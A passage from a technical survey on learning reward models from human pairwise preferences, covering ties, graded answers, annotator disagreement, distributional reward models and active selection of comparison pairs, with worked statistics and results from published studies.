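The Rao–Kupper distortion is harder to remove by rescaling because it shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. With τ at 3, a gap of 0.4 becomes 0.3 and a gap of 10 becomes 9.5. Twenty-five gains of 0.4 should be worth as much as one gain of 10, but they now add up to 7.5. An agent trained on these rewards could give up many small gains for one large gain that is actually worth less than their total. Held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the order within each pair stays the same.

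### When most answers are ties

Atari games with rare rewards produce many ties, because often neither clip contains a reward. Christiano and colleagues judged that ties are still quite informative "as long as they are not too common". They didn't test this separately. They said that comparing clips rather than single moments kept ties from ever making up a large majority of their data.

Clip length greatly affects how many pairs contain a reward. If a reward arrives at random about once in 100 steps, 98% of single-step pairs contain no reward, compared with 60% of pairs of 25-step clips. With 6,800 labels, about 135 comparisons would involve a reward if the clips were single steps, and nearly 2,700 would if they were 25 steps long.

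The reward model learns from the first few ties that uneventful clips are worth about the same. Once it gives them all similar scores, P is close to 1/2 and further ties barely change the model. Ibarz and colleagues found especially many ties in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so few of the labels in those games were informative.

### Why a teacher who calls ties can beat a perfect one

*B-Pref*, the benchmark with simulated teachers, includes two teachers that sometimes decline to choose between clips. Lee and colleagues set a threshold at a tenth of what the current policy earns in an average clip. The Equal teacher calls a tie when the difference between two clips is below the threshold. The Skip teacher drops a pair when both clips earn less than the threshold. If the average clip earns 30, the threshold is 3, so Equal treats clips that earn 30 and 32 as tied, and Skip drops a pair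 that earn 1 and 2.

On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged walker, Equal and Skip both gave better results than Oracle, which always orders the two clips correctly. Oracle's answers don't show how much better one clip is, so training keeps pushing the reward model to widen the gap between clips scoring 30 and 30.1, just as it does for clips scoring 30 and 5. Equal's ties stop the reward model from exaggerating tiny differences. Skip may help in a similar way by removing comparisons between two failures.

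Lee and colleagues also tried different ways of choosing pairs on Quadruped, with 2,000 questions to the Equal teacher. Choosing pairs the reward model was uncertain about produced more ties but also higher returns. Uncertain pairs are often close, so they produce more ties, and the clear answers among them may be unusually useful. The result therefore doesn't show that ties caused the improvement.

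How much a reward model learns from a tie also depends on the kind of uncertainty used to select the pair. One method selects pairs on which several reward models disagree. If one model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred and another gives it 10%, a tie corrects both. Another method selects pairs for which a single model gives each trajectory a 50% chance. A tie doesn't change that model because it matches the prediction, so any benefit must come from answers in which the person picks one trajectory.

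Recording ties doesn't always make a measurable difference. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tested it with 10,000 synthetic labels on three puzzle environments. The comparisons were used to train a model that predicts what happens next, rather than a reward model. Recording ties as half and half reduced the error in some cases and increased it in others, but most of the differences were within the margin of error.

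### Ties in language-model training

The clearest test of ties in language models uses DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with versions based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). They assumed that evenly matched pairs tie half the time, as in the examples above.

For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 versions of each sentence, and a program scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used an existing dataset and treated about 14,000 pairs, or 15%, as ties because a model trained with DPO could hardly separate the two summaries in each pair.

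Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for each pair, so one side of each tie was labelled the winner. For translations, this was the one with the slightly higher score, and for summaries it was the one the dataset already marked as preferred. The two DPO variants that modelled ties performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the original model.

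The ties had a larger effect on the model's implied rewards for new translations. After training only on clear pairs, the average reward gap between tied translations was 0.7, but the standard deviation was 13.2, so the model often gave one of two nearly equal translations a much higher reward. After training with ties and the Rao–Kupper version, the average gap was 0.0 and the standard deviation was 1.3. The share of new pairs that the model correctly classified as clear or tied rose from 60% to 73%, but its accuracy on clear pairs alone fell from 87% to 75%.

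Liu and colleagues also found advantages from modelling ties, but their evidence is weaker. In a simulation with known rewards, the Rao–Kupper fit estimated reward gaps more accurately than the Bradley–Terry fit, by 0.02 to 0.04 on average. They also used two language models to look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's dataset. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%), and Qwen2 labelled 3,553 (about 2%). There may have been so few ties because Anthropic had already removed the weakest preferences.

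So few ties would have had little effect, so Liu and colleagues trained on smaller sets with a higher share of them. The tie-aware version beat ordinary DPO more often as that share rose, and its advantage was clear when every pair was a tie. But in that case the tie-aware loss leaves the model unchanged, because the model's implied reward gaps start at zero. The result shows that leaving a model alone is better than training it on nearly arbitrary choices, but it isn't strong evidence that ties improve a reward model.

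They also adjusted DPO to allow for ties that annotators had not been able to report. With a small model, accuracy rose from 53% to 60%. With a larger one, the adjusted version's responses won 56% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 54% of those judged by Qwen2, not counting ties. The adjustment leaves the order within each pair unchanged, so accuracy probably rose because it changed how strongly each pair affected training.

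None of these experiments used ties reported by people. Researchers who rank AI systems from comparisons have not settled on one way to handle ties either. *OSCAR* (2026) compares seven statistical models for ranking them. Six count a tie as half a win for each system, and one uses Davidson's model.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A graded answer can show the size of a gap as well as its direction. The simplest way to use the grade is to subtract a margin m from the gap in the loss:

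loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ − m)))]

Meta used this method for Llama 2, with a larger margin when annotators expressed a stronger preference. If the predicted gap is 1, a margin of 1 lowers the predicted chance of the recorded answer from 73% to 50% and almost doubles the gradient that widens the gap. When the margin m is ln τ, this is also the Rao–Kupper loss for a pair that isn't tied. The full Rao–Kupper model also has a loss for ties, which pulls the scores of close items back together. A margin alone doesn't do this.

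A more complete approach extends the Rao–Kupper scale with more cut-off points. Suppose annotators say "much better" when they perceive a difference of more than 2, and "slightly better" otherwise. For an evenly matched pair, the graded answer carries only 18% more information than a plain choice. At a gap of 3, it carries more than four times as much, because annotators would almost always choose the same trajectory but their grades would still vary. Even unlimited grades could raise the information to only 1/3 per answer, whatever the gap.

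These gains depend on people using the grades consistently. One person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", so the cut-off points may have to differ between annotators. People may also say "slightly" because they are unsure, even if they would see a large difference once they understood the comparison.

Some projects use grades only to decide which pairs to keep. Chen and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO on pairs graded "better" or "significantly better" and discarded the closer ones. Chen and colleagues' own results support discarding close pairs for ordinary DPO. But Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence answers made their reward model worse. The results may differ because the tied translations were the closest of 32 versions, so their labels contained almost no signal, whereas an unsure annotator is still right more often than not.

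Declaring a tie can lose information when annotators are able to report fine differences. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) studies a method in which people rank items and use cards to show how far apart they are. In a simulation, the researchers merged items whose true values were close, which removed one gap measurement for each merged item. When this produced ties in 37% of sessions, one measure of ranking quality fell from 0.418 to 0.335.

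### When a tie option saves labels

The benefit of a tie option depends mainly on what annotators would do without it. In the Rao–Kupper example, allowing ties halves the number of labels needed for evenly matched pairs if annotators would otherwise flip a coin, but saves only about 11% if they would otherwise choose the item that seemed even slightly better. At a gap of 2, it saves about half in either case, because answers split 71% for the better item, 25% for a tie and 4% for the worse item give more information about the gap than a choice that favours the better item 88% of the time.

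A tie option can also let annotators avoid thinking. If they choose it without properly judging the pair in more than about one answer in nine, the 11% saving on evenly matched pairs disappears. This is a reason to limit ties to items that look the same, as the 2017 instructions did, and to check how often each annotator uses the option.

The saving is also lost if the project discards the ties. Half-and-half labels are a good default for a reward model, since they need no extra parameters and keep nearly all the information. A separate tie model is more useful when the size of the reward matters, or in DPO, where forced choices on close pairs did measurable harm. "Can't tell" needs its own button in every case, because recording it as a tie would pull together the scores of items that may be very different. A tie also differs from a pair on which half the annotators strongly prefer A and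 half strongly prefer B, although the fitted gap is zero in both cases.

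## Disagreement between annotators

Two people who compare the same pair of AI responses usually agree 60% to 80% of the time. If mistakes cause all the disagreement, a project with 73% agreement needs about 2.2 times as many labels as one with perfect agreement. If people disagree because they want different things, extra labels only measure the split more precisely.

### How often people agree

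Agreement rates depend on whose answers are compared and how hard the pairs are. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80% when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. After discussing the pairs, they agreed about 95% of the time.

*TaP* (2025) reports how often people agreed on 300 pairs of language-model responses. *Safe RLHF* (2023) measured agreement among crowdworkers who gave one preference covering both helpfulness and safety. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated their own comparisons three days later.

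| Source | Whose answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and other researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers and other labellers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who supplied the training data | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group of labellers | 77% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |
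| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers and other crowdworkers | 62% |
| *TaP* | Annotators and other annotators | Nearly 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people, three days apart | 68% |

Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose from four options and matched the researchers' choices 38% of the time for cheerful stories and 46% for summaries. Guessing would have matched 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two options.

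Some datasets report much higher agreement because they drop the answers that disagree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) collected three to five answers on each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and removed the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement on the remaining pairs was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a filter like this raises agreement even among careless annotators. With two options, any five answers include three that match, so five coin flips would pass the filter with perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on the dataset's six-point scale.

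### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

A reward model can't predict people's answers perfectly if people don't predict one another's. Suppose all annotators share the same considered judgements, but each reverses a share ε of their answers at random. Two annotators agree if both are right or both slip, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε²

which rearranges to

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)²

With 73% agreement between annotators, the error rate is 16%, so a reward model that always found the right answer would match 84% of the labels. This maximum is higher than the agreement rate because only the label can be wrong when the model is compared with it, whereas either annotator can be wrong when two are compared.

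The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in certain pairs. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two annotators then agree 73% of the time, and no reward model can be more than 73% accurate, because any prediction on a split pair matches an annotator's choice only half the time. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%.

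Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose answers they had been trained on, which is about as well as another labeller would have done. The highest achievable accuracy might have been close to that or more than ten points higher. The models were 70% accurate for labellers whose answers they had not been trained on, which suggests that the labellers' preferences had a lot in common.

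Researchers can estimate the ceiling more directly when they have several answers per pair. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had five professional designers compare the same AI-generated posters, logos and other graphics. They estimated the ceiling for a single designer's accuracy at 74%. A small network trained on the designers' answers reached 61%, 13 percentage points below that ceiling.

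Accuracy also tends to fall on pairs that people disagree about. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward models' scores tracked human ratings less closely when people disagreed about the responses. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found the same pattern in an AI judge's labels. All five of its human annotators agreed in only about a quarter of cases. Part of any such drop is unavoidable, because the highest possible accuracy is lower on those pairs.

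### The cost if disagreement is only error

If annotators slip at rate ε, a label for an evenly matched pair carries (1 − 2ε)² of the information it would carry without slips. This fraction equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so a project can estimate it without knowing which answers are right.

| Agreement rate | Error rate | Information kept | Labels needed, compared with perfect agreement |
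|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.90 | 1.1 times as many |
| 80% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.7 times as many |
| 73% | 16% | 0.46 | 2.2 times as many |
| 63% | 25% | 0.26 | 3.8 times as many |

The table assumes that everyone has the same error rate. If two groups have different error rates, ε₁ and ε₂, the agreement rate A between them satisfies 2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). The 63% agreement in Anthropic's data was between researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers made no errors, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%, and learning from their labels would take about 15 times as many labels as learning from error-free ones, instead of 3.8 times.

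The formula overstates the number of labels needed if some of the disagreement comes from close pairs, because that disagreement doesn't increase the number needed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two annotators who make no mistakes still agree only 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1.65, because each prefers the worse item 16% of the time.

### Slips or different tastes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement isn't error. They studied two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. They then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause. The table shows the main causes, and a pair can have more than one.

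| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Even the mistakes are not always slips by an annotator, since two people can notice the same false claim and disagree about how much it matters. But the researchers inferred these causes from the text, which shows differences in length but not an annotator's lapses of attention. Leaving out pairs with only slight preferences also removed many of the close pairs, where uncertainty is most common.

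Annotators also disagreed about the stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* Their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.07 on a scale similar to 2A − 1. If slips caused all the disagreement, the study would have needed about 14 times as many labels as with perfect agreement. But one annotator chose the stories from reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them only 37% of the time overall. For six of the seven annotators, the overall choice also closely followed their rating of at least one particular quality. The paper concludes that the annotators weighted the qualities differently. However, each annotator rated the qualities and made the overall choice for the same pair of stories, so an arbitrary first impression could have influenced both.

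Votes from different people, however many there are, can't show whether disagreement comes from mistakes or from different preferences. If 16% of the votes on each pair go against the majority, they look the same whether everyone makes a mistake 16% of the time or a different 16% of people sincerely disagree on each pair. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, estimates from 72% agreement on three-way labels that each annotator was right 84% of the time. Its model, which treats disagreement as error, correctly predicts how often all three annotators agreed, but a model with sincere minorities of the same size would predict it equally well.

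Asking the same people again can separate the two explanations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again 68% of the time. Two equally inconsistent people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, so inconsistency alone could explain much of the disagreement between people. The 68% figure comes from only 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points. People repeated 74% of their "much better" answers and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from uncertainty about close pairs.

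Whether a sincere minority answer counts as an error also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and having the authority to decide. Stiennon and colleagues hired labellers to apply the researchers' own standard, so even a sincere answer that departed from it was an error. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, which *Three Models* treats as providing evidence. If annotators have the authority to decide, a minority answer is a legitimate vote, and removing it changes the result.

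### One reward model for opposed groups

Suppose 51% of annotators strongly prefer response A and 49% strongly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(51/49), or about 0.04, the same gap it would fit if every annotator thought the responses were nearly equal. It takes about 9,600 labels to reduce the 95% margin of error to one percentage point, the difference between 51% and an even split. For a 60–40 split, where the difference is ten points, it takes about 96. At either sample size, a significance test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time.

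Collecting more labels doesn't help people who hold the minority preference. If 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, the fitted reward gap settles at 0.41, and a policy that simply maximises reward gives everyone A. A weak preference for A shared by everyone would produce the same gap, but then nobody would mind much which response they received.

Reward models often treat a divisive pair as if it had a clear winner. Zhang and colleagues trained one kind of reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores from 1 to 5. The average gap between the rewards it gave the two responses was 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 1.34 for pairs on which they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual answer instead of the majority choice made them less confident overall, but their predictions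 still didn't distinguish divisive pairs from agreed ones.

### When the fitted score overrides a majority

With three or more responses, the reward model can score one response above another that most people prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average chance that an annotator prefers it to another response, and this gives the same order as average rank. The proof assumes unlimited labels and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

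Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Share who prefer it | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other two responses, but the reward model gives B the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This happens because the model has to place all three responses on one scale, and B's unanimous wins over C raise B's score.

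The choice of pairs can reverse this result. If annotators compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score even though their preferences are the same. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

A Borda count isn't necessarily worse than majority rule. In the example, B is nobody's last choice, while 40% of people like A least. But neither rule measures how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants (US government grants for low-income students), so the chatbot learns to mention them less. Suppose reading about the grants lowers reward by 1 unit for each of the 80%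 of users with high incomes and raises it by 20 for each of the rest. The average user gains 3.2 units, but responses that leave the information out win 80% of the comparisons.

They also prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited labels. The proof assumes that each person always chooses the response they like better, however slight the preference. If people answered less consistently on close pairs, repeated answers from the same person could reveal how strong their preferences were.

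### Several votes on one pair or one vote on several

A majority vote is usually a poor use of labels, whether one person answers three times or three people answer once each. With a 20% error rate, a majority of three on an evenly matched pair gives about 0.63 times as much information as one error-free answer, while three answers about three different pairs give 1.08 times as much in total.

Part of this loss comes from discarding the size of the majority. Training on all three answers instead also gives 1.08, but all of it concerns the gap between the same two items. New pairs then have the advantage of showing the reward model more kinds of behaviour.

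*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary classification, where workers sort examples into categories. Under its theory, labeling each example once is the best use of a fixed number of labels if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In its experiments, labeling each example once was still best when workers were much less accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeller. They still usually collected only one label per pair so that they could label more pairs.

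Repeated votes are worth buying in several situations:

- **The pairs are expensive to make.** With a 20% error rate, a majority of three gives more information for the money if a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an answer. This could easily be true of crashes staged with a physical robot.
- **The labels are for testing.** Slips in a test set lower every reward model's measured accuracy, and repeated votes help to estimate the ceiling.
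- **The project needs to check its annotators.** Between 10% and 20% of the questions that Stiennon and colleagues gave each labeller came from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement without repeating every question.
- **The split itself matters.** One answer per pair can't show directly which pairs divide people.

### Training annotators and asking narrower questions

Discussion raised agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' researchers from 73% to 95%. If agreement rose because they made fewer slips, each answer would carry about twice as much information. But people who have discussed a pair no longer answer independently. If they agree because one of them persuaded the others, the formula overestimates the gain.

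Screening doesn't always raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues screened the labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data, partly for their ability to spot harmful responses. Unscreened labellers from the same companies agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones did. The screening may still have worked, since labellers can also agree when they all miss the same problem.

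Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers for writing sophisticated and varied messages to the chatbot, rather than for agreement. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. On about 320 test pairs, their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. This could happen if training averaged out some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

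Another option is to split a question that mixes two standards. *Safe RLHF*'s crowdworkers agreed 62% of the time when they gave one overall judgment, but 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately. If slips caused all the disagreement, the two separate answers would together provide 0.71 units of information, compared with 0.47 for two overall answers about different pairs. Splitting the question would then be worthwhile even though it doubles the answers per pair. The project must also decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, which each crowdworker previously did alone.

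### A reward model for each annotator or group

Separate reward models keep opposed preferences apart, but each one learns from fewer labels. The linear theory gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. With n comparisons of nearly even pairs and d features, the squared error in a predicted gap is about 4d/n. Suppose two groups of equal size each differ from the average of the two by a typical gap of δ. One shared model has a squared error of about δ² + 4d/n for each group, and two separate models have 8d/n. Separate models are better when

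n > 4d/δ²

The total is about 1,000 comparisons with 65 features and a δ of 0.5, about 4,200 if δ is 0.25 instead, and 64,000 with 4,000 features and a δ of 0.5. Forty annotators who each needed their own model would require 39 times as many comparisons as two groups. A small project does better to pool its annotators' labels when they mostly agree.

LEMUR gives each teacher a separate reward model. In Adikari and colleagues' main Cheetah experiments, one teacher preferred speed and the other preferred efficiency. Each teacher answered 300 questions per session and 3,900 overall. The total number of answers grows with the number of teachers, so two teachers gave 7,800 and four would give 15,600. Performance improved with more answers, but even 260 per teacher produced adequate policies.

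A single reward model trained on both teachers' pooled labels made little progress. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because a method that learned a separate reward model for each teacher and trained one policy on their average also made little progress. LEMUR trains six policies that balance the teachers differently, and the researchers scored it for each teacher using the policy that served that teacher best. Methods with only one policy couldn't benefit from this scoring, which is fair if each user can choose a policy but not if everyone has to share one.

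In the human test, two researchers gave 200 answers each. One preferred fast running and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement, and LEMUR learned a policy that balanced the two. This was judged from the robot's movements because neither person's true reward was available.

### Reward models that predict a range of opinion

A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

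Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, it is 64%. An ordinary reward model could express the 64% only as a small gap.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional models on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. For each model, they calculated how much of the variation in scores the responses explained. With the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture. The lower share for the mixture revealed the conflict between the two standards, even though the model had no information about which one each annotator had used.

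They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that ranked each response by a score near the bottom of its predicted range preferred the harmful answer for 13%, because harmful but helpful answers had a wide range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

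This method can learn from one answer per pair. Zhang and colleagues instead used several answers per pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their bell-curve model was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model, at 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2, and it was better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on. When compared with a pair that annotators agreed on, a divisive pair received the higher disagreement score 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%.

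Those gains required four answers on each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs, or 40,000 answers in all. When Zhang and colleagues trained Siththaranjan and colleagues' version on the same datasets, without the ties and preference strengths, it was only 53% and 57% accurate. That version had matched an ordinary model's accuracy on Anthropic's much larger dataset, so it may need more pairs.

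## Choosing which pairs to ask about, and when

A program can choose pairs at random or choose those whose answers should improve the reward model more. Choosing informative pairs, known as active selection, has helped in some experiments, made no difference in others and sometimes done harm. Asking questions throughout training has worked more consistently than asking them all at the start, because the agent keeps learning behaviour that the early comparisons didn't include. The largest reported reduction in labels came from combining active selection with questions throughout training. A language model trained this way on fewer than 20,000 synthetic labels matched one trained on 200,000.

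### Disagreement sampling

Christiano and colleagues looked for pairs on which several reward models disagreed:

1. The program trains three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so one answer may appear twice in a sample and another not at all.
2. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it plans to ask about.
3. Each reward model predicts the answer for every candidate.
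4. The program calculates the variance of the three predictions and shows the annotator the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

Suppose the three models give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred. The variance is 0.107, and whichever clip the annotator picks, at least one model's prediction was badly wrong. If all three give 95%, the variance is zero and training on the answer will probably change them little.

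Selection could be especially useful for rare events. If something appears in 1 clip in 1,000, 700 random pairs contain it 1.4 times on average. The 7,000 candidate pairs contain it about 14 times, so the program could select them all. But this works only if the reward models' predictions differ for those pairs. If all three models score a crash like ordinary driving, the program won't select it.

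Three models also give only a very rough measure of disagreement. If their predictions follow a bell curve, the standard error of a variance estimated from three models is as large as the variance itself. With 100 models, it is 14% of the variance. A program that uses three models and selects the tenth of pairs with the highest estimated variance will pick some pairs on which the models differ by chance.

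The models can also disagree about a pair when the answer wouldn't improve the policy. For example, they may still disagree about which of two falls is worse long after the robot has learned not to fall. Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs "a crude approximation" and say that a program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information.

### Entropy, coverage and experimental design

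Entropy sampling needs only one reward model. It picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50, which can include uninformative pairs of nearly identical clips. Disagreement sampling avoids such pairs because all its models predict 50% for them.

Coverage sampling selects varied pairs without using the predictions. *B-Pref* treats each candidate pair as a point whose coordinates are the robot's measurements at every step of both clips, then chooses points so that no candidate is far from a chosen one. Hybrid methods narrow the candidates to uncertain pairs, then pick a varied subset.

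Experimental design is a branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, and x lists the differences between two clips' features, the information collected so far is summarised by the matrix

V = λI + Σ xxᵀ

where the sum runs over the pairs already chosen and λI is a small starting value. D-optimal design picks pairs that make the determinant of V as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Adding one more pair multiplies the determinant by

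1 + xᵀV⁻¹x

Suppose the features are speed and steadiness, and λ is 1. A pair that differs by two units of speed multiplies the determinant by 5. Choosing it again would multiply the determinant by only 1.8, while a pair that differs by 1.5 units of steadiness would multiply it by 3.25, so the program chooses the steadiness pair next. This makes the method useful for choosing many pairs at once, since picking pairs by their individual uncertainty can fill a batch with near-copies.

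The quantity xᵀV⁻¹x measures how uncertain the pair's reward gap is. Zhao and Jun object that a very uncertain gap may not matter if it is already clear which item is better. They score each pair by the margin of error in its estimated gap minus the size of that gap, and ask about the pair with the highest score.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 ± 2 | 1 to 5 | −1 |
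| B | 0.5 ± 1.5 | −1 to 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 ± 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.05 |

A method that picks the widest range would choose pair A, and entropy sampling would choose pair C. In both pairs, the whole range is above zero, so the order is already settled. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair B, where either item could still be better. That rule suits a project that needs the right order. If the size of the gap matters, as with the penalty for a crash, pair A may still be worth asking about.

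Any method that favours uncertain pairs makes the labelled data harder than average. Testing the reward model on those pairs will underestimate its accuracy on ordinary ones, so a project needs a separate test set of randomly chosen pairs.

### A mixed record on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with random choice on robot tasks and Atari games. Disagreement sampling helped on some tasks and made results worse on others.

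Ibarz and colleagues tried the same method on Atari. It did no better than random choice, and the extra reward models slowed training, so they went back to one reward model and random clips. All their results with 1,133 to 6,800 labels therefore come from randomly chosen pairs.

Lee and colleagues had more success with PEBBLE on Quadruped. Over ten runs with 1,000 or 2,000 synthetic labels, disagreement and entropy sampling led to higher returns than random choice, even though they selected more ties. Coverage sampling did not improve on random choice and took longer to run.

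These studies differ in too many ways to show why selection worked on Quadruped and not on Atari, but the variety of the candidates may be one reason. PEBBLE's robot explores before it receives any feedback, so the program can choose from many kinds of movement. In an Atari game with rare rewards, most candidate pairs may be equally uninformative, and no selection rule can pick a pair that shows a reward the agent has never reached.

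Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested D-optimal design on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The simplest version of their algorithm used five comparisons between 150-step trajectories in each of 30 rounds, or 150 in all. The version with selection collected pairs until the determinant had doubled, then chose comparisons one at a time. It stopped once these comparisons provided as much information as comparing every collected pair once.

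Both versions did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which used 4.9 million values of the true reward. The version with selection got the best results over ten runs and needed far fewer comparisons. It also let annotators answer a whole batch in parallel, so the learning program didn't have to wait after each question. But balancing a pole is an easy task, and a program gave all the answers instead of human annotators.

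### Choosing from existing language data

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Anthropic's comparisons. The program chose 50 pairs at a time, looked up the recorded answers and refitted the reward model. A 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 turned the text into features, and training changed only the weights on those features.

Over 50 runs, their rule produced more accurate reward models than random choice or any of four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Zhao and Jun attribute this to the method not using the answers. Entropy sampling started slowly and eventually almost caught up. Zhao and Jun's score combines the strengths of both, since its margin of error resembles the criterion in D-optimal design and its estimated gap is what entropy sampling uses.

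They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and on average both rated those from Zhao and Jun's rule above those from every alternative, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Entropy sampling can do much worse than choosing pairs at random. In an artificial test with 100 pairs, 60 had a clear winner and 40 were close, and the close pairs all tested the same combination of features. Entropy sampling mostly chose the close pairs, so the labels gave little information about the other features. Even after 20,000 labels, it had settled the order of far fewer pairs than random choice had.

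These experiments favour selection more than a new project would. The features were fixed, so the linear theory behind the rule applied, and the program could look up any answer immediately. The experiments also chose pairs from an existing dataset, so they don't test whether selection helps when the policy, and therefore the supply of responses, keeps changing.

### Why early answers go out of date

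Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, so the agents sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they kept the ball in play indefinitely by repeating the same sequence of shots.

The likely reason is that a beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few. Clips of its play can teach the reward model that missing the ball is bad, but they contain little evidence about how to win a point. Once the agent can return every shot, the reward model needs comparisons between a long rally and a winning shot, and more labels on the beginner's clips would have added little.

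Even labels collected while training a successful agent may not be enough to train another. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run on each game, which had been trained on the full 6,800 labels, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training, because the new agent had a finished reward model from the start.

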